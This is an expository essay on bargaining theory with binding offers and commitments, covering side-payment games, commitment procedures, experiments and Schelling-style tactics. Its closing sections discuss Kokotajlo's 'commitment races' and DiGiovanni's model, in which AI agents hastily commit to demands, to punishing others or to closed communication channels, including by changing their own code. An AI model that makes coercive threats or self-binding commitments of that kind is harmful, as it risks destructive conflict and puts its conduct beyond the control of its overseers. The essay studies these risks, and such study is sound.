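*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) studies what happens when players bargain through binding offers. In its main example, two people decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth another 3, but contributing costs 5. A lone contributor therefore gets 4 − 5 = −1, and two contributors get 7 − 5 = 2 each.

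| | Player 2 Contributes | Player 2 Withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 Withholds** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without side payments both players withhold and get 0. Before they play, they can simultaneously make public, binding offers to pay each other. The payments can be any size and can depend on both players' actions. Both players know all the payoffs, and enforcement is free.

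Suppose each player promises to pay 2 if the other contributes. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A player who withholds instead gets 4 but owes 2, and so gains nothing by withholding. Both Contribute is now an equilibrium, as Coase's reasoning suggests.

But each player has a reason to make a different offer. Player 1 can instead promise to pay player 2 slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for each contribution that *either* of them makes. If player 2 still promises 2 for player 1's contribution, the game becomes:

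| | Player 2 Contributes | Player 2 Withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Player 1 Withholds** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 now does better by withholding, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can see this, so it contributes and gets 0.1 instead of 0. Player 1 has raised its payoff from 2 to 2.9 by paying player 2 to be the only contributor.

Player 1 promises a payment for its own contribution because player 2 is still offering it 2 to contribute. If player 1 offered 1.1 only for player 2's contribution, there would be a second equilibrium in which player 1 contributes alone and gets 1. By promising to give back part of the reward, player 1 makes it clear that it won't contribute.

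Jackson and Wilkie trace the failure to the players' incentives, since each player uses its offers to steer the other's behaviour to its own advantage. The failure is not caused by problems with information, contracting costs or enforcement.

### What each player can secure with its own offers

The same reasoning rules out every other pair of offers that might support Both Contribute. If only player 1 could make offers, it would pay player 2 slightly more than 1 to contribute alone, enough to make up for player 2 getting −1 instead of 0. Player 1 would then keep almost 3 of its 4. A player's solo payoff is the most it can get when only it can make offers.

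Neither player can use its offers to push the other below the other's solo payoff. If player 2 promises payments to player 1, player 1 can cancel them by promising to return them in full, and then add the offer it would have made alone. In equilibrium, each player must therefore get at least its solo payoff. In this game, the solo payoffs are 3 each, or 6 in total, but both players contributing produces only 4, so no division of the 4 can give both players their solo payoffs.

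No other outcome produces 6 either, so no pair of definite offers is an equilibrium in this game, whatever the players do afterwards. If there is an equilibrium, at least one player must choose its offers at random.

In two-player games generally, an outcome can survive bargaining through definite offers only if each player ends up with at least its solo payoff after side payments. The outcome's total payoff must therefore be at least the sum of the two solo payoffs. Meeting this condition is enough if the outcome is already an equilibrium of the original game and gives each player at least its solo payoff without side payments. Neither player then offers anything. If one makes an offer anyway, they go on to play whichever equilibrium is worst for that player, which gives it no more than its solo payoff. When an outcome needs side payments to support it, meeting the condition may not be enough,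 because a player who changes its offer can still take advantage of what the other has promised.

The Work–Rest game passes the test because the solo payoffs add up to 8 and working together produces 10. A player who Works alone gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get if both rested, so its partner has to pay it slightly more than 2 to Work, and keeps almost 4 of the 6 it gets from resting. To support (5, 5), each player can promise to pay 1 if it rests while the other works. Resting while the other works then also yields 5, and neither player can get more by making a different offer.

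If one player also pays the other when both Work, they can support any split from (4, 6) to (6, 4). If they could divide the 10 using the full range of commitment devices in the folk theorem, they could support any split from (2, 8) to (8, 2). Binding offers narrow this range because they let each player secure 4 instead of 2.

The two games differ in how much a player must pay the other to cooperate alone. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total, binding offers rule out mutual cooperation if a player loses less by cooperating alone than it gains by defecting against a cooperator, because hiring the other player to cooperate alone then leaves a player better off than cooperating together. This condition holds in the public-good game, where the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, but not in the Work–Rest game, where the loss is 2 and the gain is 1.

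Jackson and Wilkie also show that side payments can spoil a game that already has efficient equilibria. In the custody game, for example, if one parent insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2. Parent 1 can promise parent 2 a payment of 2.1 whenever parent 1 yields. This makes insisting better for parent 1 in every case, so parent 2 yields, and parent 1 gets 3 without paying anything. Parent 2 can make the same promise. Each parent's solo payoff is thus at least 3, but the efficient outcomes produce only 5 in total, so neither outcome can survive a stage of definite offers. If both parents make the promise, both insist and get 0.

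In the games that Jackson and Wilkie examined, binding offers lead to efficiency in some versions of overused commons and in competition between firms that set prices. They fail to do so in public-good games with voluntary contributions and in competition between firms that choose quantities. The published version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), also covers contracts between principals and agents. Where binding offers fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to emerge that address the inefficiency by restricting which side contracts people may write or by bringing in a third party to bind both sides.

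### Why a third player helps

With three or more players, every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium of Jackson and Wilkie's game. The extra players can protect one another from the offer that undoes cooperation when there are only two players.

Suppose three players can contribute to a shared project, and player 1 plans to contribute nothing and pay the other two to contribute. Player 2 can promise to pay player 3 a large sum if player 2 contributes while player 1 withholds, and player 3 can make the same promise to player 2. If both contributed, their payments would cancel out, but either could avoid paying by withholding. Player 1 would therefore have to offer each of them enough to offset the promised sum, and if the sums are large enough, that costs more than the contributions are worth.

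Two players can't do this. Player 2 would have to promise the large sum to player 1, who could cancel it by promising to give it back. With three players, player 1 can return payments made to it but can't cancel what players 2 and 3 owe each other.

These promises are useful only if they are enforceable, even when they exceed what a player could afford. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, points out that Jackson and Wilkie set no limit on how much players can promise. They also assume that the recipient always takes the money.

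### Allowing only rewards for the other player's cooperation

One way to restore cooperation between two players is to allow fewer kinds of offers. Joel Guttman in 1978 and Hal Varian in 1994 studied procedures in which people reward each other's contributions. A common example is a donor's promise to match other gifts to a public radio station. In Varian's procedure, each player names an amount it will pay if the other cooperates. The payment can't depend on what the payer does.

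In the public-good game, this restriction removes the harmful part of player 1's offer, the payment for its own contribution, and makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium outcome. A player can offer slightly more than 2 for the other's contribution, which makes contributing the other's best choice in every case. The player can then withhold its own contribution and keep almost 4 − 2 = 2, regardless of what the other has offered. Both players must therefore get at least 2 in equilibrium, which is possible only if both contribute and split the 4 equally.

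However, Jackson and Wilkie note that any player allowed to write a richer contract than the restriction permits has a strict incentive to do so. In the public-good game, a player who can also pay for its own contribution gets 2.9 instead of 2. Someone therefore has to enforce both the offers and the limit on them.

Rewards do not solve every prisoner's dilemma. In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) set out the conditions that Qin had derived earlier. These include that the reward must be at least as large as what the recipient would gain by defecting against a cooperator, and no larger than what the payer would lose if its partner defected. If the recipient's gain exceeds the payer's loss, no reward can support mutual cooperation.

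Even when rewards work, they may not determine a single split. In the Work–Rest game, each player can offer anything from 1 to 2, and the possible splits again run from (4, 6) to (6, 4). The restriction does give a single split in the public-good game, because the amounts the players can secure add up to exactly the total they have to divide.

### Letting players refuse a payment

Yamada takes a different approach and lets players refuse money. Whether this helps depends on what the refusal can depend on.

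Suppose first that each player decides in advance, for every pair of actions, whether it would accept a payment. Mutual contribution still fails in the public-good game. To support it with payoffs of (2, 2), player 1 must owe player 2 at least 2 if only player 2 contributes, and player 2 must have agreed to accept money in that case. Player 1 can then refuse all payments from player 2 and cut its own payment to 1.5. Player 2 still contributes and gets 0.5, while player 1 withholds and gets 2.5 instead of 2.

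The result changes if acceptance can depend on what the other player has offered. Each player can then refuse the other's payments unless the other has promised exactly the amounts it specified. If player 1 cuts its promised payment to 1.5, player 2 refuses it and no longer has a reason to contribute alone. Player 1 then ends up with 0, or with 1 if it takes player 2's money and contributes by itself, instead of the 2 it would have had without the cut.

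This difference matters for conditional commitments in general. Jackson and Wilkie's offers depend on what the other player *does*, while Yamada's acceptance rules depend on what the other player *has committed to*, as the commitment devices in the folk theorem do. The range of possible outcomes is similarly wide. In a two-player game with a lottery-free equilibrium, the players can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, and any split that gives each at least what it gets in such an equilibrium. The three sets of rules have very different effects in the public-good game:

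| Rule for offers | What each player can secure | Is Both Contribute an equilibrium outcome? | Possible splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any binding offer | almost 3 | no | none |
| Rewards for the other's contribution only | almost 2 | yes, the only one | 2, 2 |
| Acceptance can depend on the offers | 0 | yes, one of several | from 0, 4 to 4, 0 |

In the first row, a player's power to improve its own position with an offer blocks cooperation. Yamada's rule removes this power by letting the other player refuse. But the same rule lets a player hold out for nearly all of the 4, because the other player gets nothing if it changes its offer. It also lets both players refuse everything and get 0.

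In Yamada's strongest version, all payments lapse if anyone refuses one. This version works for any number of players, even if nobody can promise more than they earn, as long as the original game has an equilibrium in which nobody's payoff is negative. However, it can support inefficient outcomes as well as efficient ones. In the public-good game, player 1 could contribute alone and the two players could split the resulting total of 3 equally. Each would get 1.5, less than the 2 each could have had, but neither could do better by changing only their own contract.

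### Staying out of the negotiation

A person who can refuse a payment may also be able to refuse to negotiate. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen model contract negotiations in which people own their actions and may contract about them freely. With two players, every equilibrium that meets their consistency condition is efficient, whether or not participation is compulsory. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all such equilibria are inefficient in some situations.

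For example, suppose three people can each contribute to a project at a cost of 3, and each contribution is worth 2 to each of the three. If all three sign a contract to contribute, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. If one stays out, the other two still gain by contracting with each other. They get 4 − 3 = 1 each, while the person who stayed out gets 4, so everyone would prefer to be the one who stays out. The two-person contract is stable, since neither signer can leave without ending it and getting 0, but it produces a total of 6 instead of the 9 that three contributors would produce.

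Jackson and Wilkie find that a third player helps, while Paltseva and Ellingsen find that it can hurt. The example suggests why. The two who sign would be in a stronger position if they could commit in advance to contribute only if all three do, and early commitments protect cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model, the third person can stay out before anyone negotiates. The other two then have no reason to punish that person at their own expense, which undermines cooperation.

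Dixit and Olson make a similar argument in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). They think earlier work overlooked what "voluntary" means. In their model, people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do bargain as Coase imagined. The results in a simple public-good model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. Okada considers a possible remedy in which players renegotiate any contract that does not include everyone. In the example, the person who stayed away would then have to weigh an immediate payoff of 4 against the chance that the others reopen the deal.

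### Negotiating in rounds

The rules so far concern which offers players may make, but a designer can also decide who commits and when, and what happens if someone objects. In *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, Xiong (2018) asks whether one procedure can lead to efficient outcomes in many games, even if the designer does not know which game the players face.

Xiong credits Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz with the first attempt to solve this problem, using a class of procedures called DFS mechanisms. In Xiong's account, these can always produce efficient outcomes for two players if the game has no ties of certain kinds in its payoffs, but they can't do so for four or more. The case of three players remained open.

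Xiong's own procedure has up to K rounds. In each round, the players announce, in a fixed order, the strategies they would commit to. They then take turns accepting or rejecting the whole set. If everyone accepts, the commitments become binding, and anyone who breaks them triggers a penalty that all players consider worse than any other outcome. If anyone rejects, they move to the next round. If every round ends in rejection, they play the original game without commitments.

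Adding a round can't make anyone worse off, because each player can reject everything in the first round and get what the shorter procedure would have given them. Xiong also proves that an extra round makes the players strictly better off if they haven't yet reached an efficient outcome. The number of outcomes is finite, so payoffs can't keep rising, and with enough rounds the players reach an efficient outcome. All equilibria are efficient if, whenever one player is indifferent between two outcomes, everyone else is too. Without this condition, at least one equilibrium is efficient.

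This reasoning may explain why real negotiations take many rounds. Xiong mentions the eighteen rounds of talks that preceded China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. But the proof requires the number of outcomes to be finite. If players can divide money as finely as they like, their gains could shrink with each extra round without ever running out. Jackson and Wilkie raise the same limitation about an earlier theorem by Kalai and Samet, in which repeated unanimous votes lead to an efficient agreement.

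The procedure gives every player at least what it would get without commitments, but the order of speaking can decide who gets more. In the custody game, suppose that without a deal the parents would insist at random and get 1.2 each. If they reach the last round, parent 1 speaks first and proposes to insist. Parent 2 can propose to yield and get 2, or propose to insist as well, in which case someone will reject the clash and both will get 1.2. Parent 2 therefore proposes to yield, and both accept (3, 2). Extra rounds do not help parent 2, because parent 1 can reject anything below 3 in the earlier ones. If parent 2 spoke first, it would get the 3 instead, so the parents have a new reason to argue about who goes first, even though the procedure reliably leads them to an efficient outcome.

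### An experiment with side payments

Charness and colleagues tested side payments with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They used Varian's type of offer, so participants could promise money only in return for the other player's cooperation. The three games were prisoner's dilemmas in which the two roles had different payoffs, measured in cents.

| | Both cooperate | Only player 1 cooperates | Only player 2 cooperates | Both defect | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments |
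|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 40, 52 | 8, 60 | 52, 8 | 28, 24 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| **Game 2** | 32, 52 | 4, 60 | 40, 8 | 20, 24 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| **Game 3** | 44, 36 | 8, 44 | 52, 0 | 32, 28 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Each game had three sessions with 16 participants. Two sessions allowed side payments, and the third was a control. Participants played 25 periods, and the computer drew new partners and roles for each one. In the sessions with payments, both players simultaneously offered a whole number of cents, saw each other's offers, and then chose whether to cooperate.

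Cooperation roughly quadrupled in all three games. Charness and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, in which cooperation rose from 26 per cent to about 50 per cent. If players can offer any amount, theory predicts only one pair of payoffs in the Andreoni–Varian game, (5, 8), because the players' solo payoffs add up to 13, the same total they produce by cooperating.

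The games used by Charness and colleagues leave more to settle. In Game 1, mutual cooperation can follow if player 1 offers between 8 and 16 and player 2 offers between 12 and 20. Player 1 then gets between 36 and 52 of the total of 92. Suitable offers also don't make cooperation the best choice in every case. If player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16, for example, the payoffs become:

| | Player 2 Cooperates | Player 2 Defects |
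|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **Player 1 Defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. In theory, players who look further ahead can rule out mutual defection. If player 2 expected it, they could raise their offer to 21, which would make cooperation better for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 could then defect and still get 60 − 21 = 39, more than 24. Charness and colleagues doubted that participants would work this out, which makes the amount of cooperation more impressive.

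Among pairs of offers in the suitable range, identical offers led to mutual cooperation most often, even though they leave the payoffs from mutual cooperation unchanged. In theory, all pairs in that range should work equally well. The table shows how often both players cooperated after making suitable offers.

| | Offers widen the payoff gap | Offers are identical | Offers narrow the payoff gap |
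|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 40% | 77% | 52% |
| **Game 2** | 47% | 67% | 61% |
| **Game 3** | 23% | 35% | 32% |

Some of these percentages are based on few pairs of offers (only 20 and 22 for the first two in Game 1), but the order is the same in all three games. The standard models of fairness that Charness and colleagues considered do not predict this order, because those models favour offers that bring the players' final payoffs closer together.

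Identical offers may have worked as a focal point. In Game 2, offers of 9 and 9 are the lowest pair that gives each player a strict reason to cooperate if they expect the other to cooperate. Participants chose this pair 27 times, and both cooperated in 23 of those cases. The corresponding pair in Game 1 is 9 and 13, which nobody chose.

Participants cared about the size of the payoff gap. They chose suitable offers that narrowed it 358 times and offers that widened it 170 times. However, a narrower gap made participants significantly more likely to cooperate only when the change favoured them, which Charness and colleagues describe as a kind of self-serving bias.

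Offers that only just compensated the other player were less effective. If player 2 offers exactly 12 in Game 1, player 1 gets 40 by cooperating or by defecting against a cooperator, so player 1 gains nothing from cooperating, while player 2 gains 32. Charness and colleagues compare this to offering nothing to someone who can reject the division at no cost. When at least one player had no strict incentive to cooperate, the probability of mutual cooperation was about 32 percentage points lower, other things being equal.

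These results are good evidence that people can use simple rewards to reach an efficient outcome. The participants were a favourable group, though, since the researchers recruited students with high grades or majors in mathematics or science. The results also don't test the failure that Jackson and Wilkie described, because participants couldn't promise payments that depended on their own actions, and in all three games the solo payoffs add up to less than the total from mutual cooperation. In Game 1, for example, the solo payoffs are 36 and 40, and the total is 92. To test whether people undo cooperation with better offers, researchers would need to use a game like the public-good example, where hiring a lone cooperator is cheap, and let participants write the richer contracts.

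## Committing first to a large share

In Xiong's procedure, each parent in the custody case wants to speak first, but the designer sets the order. When nobody sets the order, a player can try to go first by committing to a demand before the other side does.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treats such commitments as the main tool of bargaining over who gets how much. A buyer and a seller usually both prefer a range of prices to no sale. Each knows that the other would concede rather than lose the deal, so neither can simply insist on a price and be believed. Schelling concludes that reasoning about the situation won't reveal the final price, so he looks at the bargainers' tactics. He focuses on the tactic of irreversibly giving up some of one's own freedom to choose, in full view of the other side.

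### Binding oneself to a demand

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. A claim that $16,000 is the buyer's limit would be false and hard to prove, so the buyer makes it true with an enforceable bet, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if the price goes any higher. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000. If the seller has no better offer than $16,000, the buyer gets the house at that price.

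The bet is vulnerable because the third party collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. The seller can therefore threaten to sell at that price unless the third party releases the buyer for a modest sum. Schelling suggests that the buyer bet with so many people that it would be impractical for the seller to negotiate with them all.

Negotiators have less artificial ways to bind themselves. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 can convince their members that anything much below $2 would be a failure, and then truthfully tell management that they would lose their posts if they accepted less. A government can negotiate under a law that its legislature won't meet in time to change.

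A player can also use a conditional commitment to demand a large share. Suppose player 1 in the Work–Rest game publicly picks a device that names the outcome worth (5.5, 2.5), with Rest as the fallback, before player 2 picks one. Player 2 gets 2.5 by matching it and 2 by naming something else, so it matches. This is one of the outcomes the folk theorem allows, and player 1 gets it by committing first.

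The advantage depends on the other side hearing of the commitment in time. Schelling imagines a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When the parties bargain face to face, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If they bargain by letter, the buyer may sign a commitment to $16,000 while the seller's commitment to $19,000 is already in the post, so there is no sale. A party known to be unreachable by letter has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't stop them from signing their own, and only the other side's restraint can prevent a stalemate.

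### When both sides try it

Vincent Crawford formalized this idea in 1982. As Dutta (2012) explains in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, both players first announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, each player decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other left it. Backing down carries a penalty, such as a lost election. Neither player knows its own penalty when it makes its demand, and each learns only its own before the second decision.

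Crawford showed that two rational players can fail to agree. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports Crawford's more surprising finding that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement if high costs are *unlikely*.

The reason is easiest to see in a variant that Dutta analyses, where both players learn both costs before deciding whether to back down. Suppose they are dividing 10, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a cost so high that it will never back down. Otherwise, backing down is free. They could both demand 5 and take no risk. The table shows what happens if player 1 demands almost 10 and player 2 still demands 5.

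| Who faces a high cost | Chance | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 | 16% | almost 10 |
| Only player 2 | 16% | 5 |
| Neither | 64% | at least 5 |
| Both | 4% | 0 |

Player 1 expects at least about 5.6 from the gamble, so it is worthwhile. This holds whenever the chance of a high cost is below one-half, because both players then rarely get stuck at once. Above one-half, the gamble can be worth less than 5, and both players demanding half can be an equilibrium. Dutta finds that equilibria with disagreement also exist in that case.

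### Why each player demands everything

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008. In their model, each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost to attempt a commitment to some demand. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. A player who stays flexible or whose attempt fails gets whatever the other's demand leaves. If both commitments hold and the demands are incompatible, both players get nothing.

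Suppose two players bargain over a surplus of 10 and would split it equally if neither had a working commitment. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) restates Ellingsen and Miettinen's two-step argument against expecting each player to commit to 5.

First, committing to 5 or less is never worthwhile, because a flexible player also gets 5 from a partner who is flexible or commits to 5, and avoids the cost of committing. Second, suppose a player considers committing to 7. The other player will never commit to 5 or less, so a demand of 7 succeeds only against a partner without a working commitment. The player can do better by committing to 10 with probability 0.7 and staying flexible otherwise. Against a flexible partner, this mix yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 if commitments always hold, which is more than 7. Against a committed partner, it never yields less than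 demanding 7 would, and it costs less on average. The same reasoning eliminates every demand between 5 and 10, and it still works if commitments can fail.

That leaves two choices, staying flexible or demanding everything. With q = 0.9, a player whose partner demands everything gets 5 if the partner's commitment fails, so staying flexible is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the player demands everything too, it gets 10 when only its own commitment holds (9 per cent of the time) and 5 when neither holds (1 per cent). This is worth 0.95 before the cost of committing, so both players demand everything if that cost is below 0.45. They then fight whenever both commitments hold, which happens with probability q², or 81 per cent of the time. Each player expects 0.95 before the cost of committing, compared with 5 from an equal split.

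| Chance that a commitment holds | Chance of conflict | Expected payoff for each player | Highest cost at which both still commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

More reliable commitments make both players worse off, until the commitments become perfectly reliable. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain that even a small chance that the other's commitment will fail gives a player a reason to commit too, in the hope that only their own commitment will hold. If the partner's demand for everything is certain to hold, a player gains nothing by making the same demand and saves the cost of commitment by staying flexible. In one equilibrium, one player then takes all 10 while the other stays flexible. In another, each player demands everything with high probability. With a cost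 of 0.1, that probability is 98 per cent, and each player expects only 0.1.

The cost of committing does more harm here than its size suggests. If both players committed to 5, neither would want to demand 10, since that would be worth only 1.4 with q = 0.9. But each would rather save the cost and stay flexible, which gives the other a reason to demand everything.

### What it takes for players to demand less

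In Pei's model, the two players meet repeatedly and divide one unit of a perishable good each period. As before, each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit, here to a share of at least half, and incompatible commitments destroy that period's good. If both stay flexible, they follow the status quo, which is the division from the last period without a conflict, so every agreement sets a precedent. Pei proves that if the players are patient and the cost is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period.

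The precedent gives players a reason to pay for a moderate commitment. In the one-off game, a player gets nothing against a successful demand for everything, whether it has committed to half or stayed flexible. In Pei's game, a player who has committed to half loses this period's good but keeps the precedent of an equal split. A flexible player also loses the good, and sets a precedent that gives its partner nearly everything from then on.

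This only works if a flexible player runs some risk, so each player must occasionally demand everything. Suppose a share is worth its square root to the player who gets it, so that half is worth about 0.707 and the whole is worth 1. Committing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, and players value a payoff next period at 99 per cent of the same payoff now. Under Pei's equations, each player then demands half about 97.6 per cent of the time, stays flexible about 2.4 per cent of the time and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods. Each expects about 0.697 per period, close to the 0.707 each would get from an equal split without having to commit.

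Repetition alone would not be enough, because Pei shows that if the status quo changes in ways the players can't influence, they never commit to anything less than the whole good, just as in the one-off game. The theorem also establishes only that fair equilibria exist, and Pei describes another way to continue after one player has taken everything, in which both players demand the whole good most of the time and get almost nothing. And because commitments in this model always hold, the theorem doesn't show that precedent would restrain players who are betting on loopholes.

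Other changes to the 2008 model reduce conflict without relying on precedent. In that model, a commitment is equally likely to hold whether the demand is for 6 or for 10. In Dutta's dissertation, the penalty for abandoning a demand grows with the size of the concession, and both players know the penalties in advance.

Suppose a player who backs down loses a further unit for every unit conceded. Player 1 demands 8 out of 10 and hopes that player 2 will settle for 2. Player 2 demands 5 instead, so the demands exceed the surplus by 3. Player 1 can back down to 5, lose a further 3 and keep 2. Because player 1 demanded so much, player 2 would get only 2 by backing down and then lose 3, which is worse than no deal. Player 2 therefore sticks to its demand, and player 1 gives way.

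This argument rules out any share above 6.67. If backing down costs ten units for every unit conceded, the possible shares run only from 4.76 to 5.24. If the costs are extremely high but player 1's are always twice player 2's, player 1 gets two-thirds, because bargaining power in this model comes from having more to lose by conceding. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* develops the idea further and finds that bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. At very high costs, the model selects the same split as a rule of Ehud Kalai's that keeps the players' gains in a fixed proportion, which is the egalitarian rule when that proportion is one to one.

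How long commitments last also matters. Ellingsen and Miettinen's players can commit only before the negotiation and can't adjust later. Miettinen and Perea let both players commit to a minimum share before every round of alternating offers, and all commitments lapse when the round ends. The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, because they can see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. Only the responder commits, so the players never make conflicting commitments.

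If there is only one round and failure leaves both players with nothing, the responder can demand the whole surplus. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) found that responders in an experiment with a similar game asked for little more than half. With many rounds, the responder's advantage shrinks, because the proposer can refuse and wait for its turn to respond. If each player values a payoff in the next round at 90 per cent of the same payoff now, the first responder gets about 5.26 out of 10.

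Commitments may also decay at random, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), where uncommitted players can make new ones. The players start with incompatible demands and agree once one player's commitment decays, so they lose time instead of the whole surplus. Faster decay makes the terms more equal.

A deal between two players needs the consent of both, which may encourage large demands. Miettinen and Vanberg, in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, study groups whose members can commit to rejecting any proposal that gives them less than some minimum. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if a proposal needs unanimous support, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority or supermajority is enough, presumably because the others can leave out a member who asks for too much.

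### Committing before thinking or looking

The economic models fix when players can commit. If players can choose when to commit, they may be tempted to do so before they know much about each other. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this temptation could lead to disaster among advanced AI systems.

Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose solely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment because resisting would only make things worse. It also exploits other agents that reason the same way. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

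"First" here refers to what each agent knows about the other when it commits, not to clock time, because an agent can adjust only to commitments it has learned about. Suppose two players are dividing 10. Each can either look at what the other has done before deciding or commit blindly to a demand of 8. If both look, neither has a lead, and they split the 10 equally.

| | Player 2 looks first | Player 2 commits blindly |
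|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 looks first** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Player 1 commits blindly** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, which a player wins by committing blindly when the other looks first. In its symmetric equilibrium, each player commits blindly 60 per cent of the time, so they clash 36 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 3.2. Being known to look is a disadvantage here, although information is normally useful, because it gives the other player a reason to demand 8.

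Thinking has the same drawback. A player that works out what the other is likely to demand will want to adjust to it, so it has a reason to commit before it works this out. The problem is worse if others can predict or observe its reasoning, because then it can't bluff. Kokotajlo adds that an agent can make many commitments at once by becoming "updateless", which means following the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows.

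Commitments made in haste may clash even if their purpose is defensive. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. In the earlier example with two joint projects, player 1 would insist on 6.25 if it followed Kalai–Smorodinsky, which leaves 2.5 for player 2, but player 2 would insist on 3.33 if it followed Nash. Each would regard the other as the bully and punish it, much as Stastny and colleagues' agents sometimes punished a partner with a different norm.

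Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might not foresee this in time to choose a better commitment. It has to weigh the benefit of further thought against the risk of being too late, so it may commit while it still understands the situation poorly. All the agents would gain if everyone waited, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

Another objection is that people rarely bind themselves to ruinous fights. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually restrains them, since someone who gives in to one bully can expect more bullying. But AI systems might be able to commit simply by changing their own code, might be able to prove the change more easily, and might have less reason to worry about their reputation.

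In the essay, Kokotajlo does not estimate how early agents would commit or how often they would clash, and he is not certain that the problem is big. The economic models give his concern some support, since Ellingsen and Miettinen's players know everything about the game and still choose to clash. The models also suggest that players have much less to gain from rushing if commitments lapse quickly, or if a large demand makes it harder for the other side to concede.

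### Whether conditional commitments end the race

A player in this race can either commit to a rigid demand or give way to one. With conditional commitments, a player can also commit to treating a fair partner differently from a greedy one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, models two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who can make such commitments. Each eventually commits to a program that specifies what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program's output can depend on the other agent's program.

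In an example from DiGiovanni, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. Suppose the surplus is 10 and a fight leaves both with nothing.

| Bob's program | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any demand that Alice sticks to | 10 | 0 |
| Insists on half | 5 | 5 |
| Is the same as Alice's | 5 | 5 |
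| Insists on 7, whatever Alice does | 0 | 0 |

If Bob knows that Alice has committed to this program, he has no reason to insist on 7. Conditional commitments therefore remove the advantage of a rigid demand if Bob learns about Alice's program before he commits. The agents also can't compete to commit first if they have to choose their programs at the same time, as in Tennenholtz's original model.

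DiGiovanni drops the assumption of simultaneous choice, so agents can again race to commit first, now before bargaining starts. Bargaining starts only when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. Until then, an agent can commit to part of its program, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and by developing new ways to commit. If Bob commits to 7 during this period and Alice finds out while she is still free to choose, she gets 3 by choosing a program that concedes and nothing by choosing her original program.

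Partial commitments make hurrying less harmful. Alice could commit early to accepting no less than 5 and leave the rest of her program for later, when she knows more. She could also hand her remaining decisions to a successor that developers have trained to follow a particular decision theory. DiGiovanni's other examples include writing norms of impartiality into a document that governs an AI model's behaviour and that outsiders can check, and separating an agent's first demands from a later attempt to renegotiate them. But a minimum is itself a demand, so if Bob has just as hastily set his own minimum at 7, neither can use the remaining flexibility to avoid a fight.

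Closing a communication channel works like being out of reach of Schelling's letters. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she has committed to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects Alice to change her behaviour when she learns of it. Alice can try to show him that she won't by closing her channel until she can prove her own commitment. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might also close his channel, and then both would commit without knowing what the other had done.

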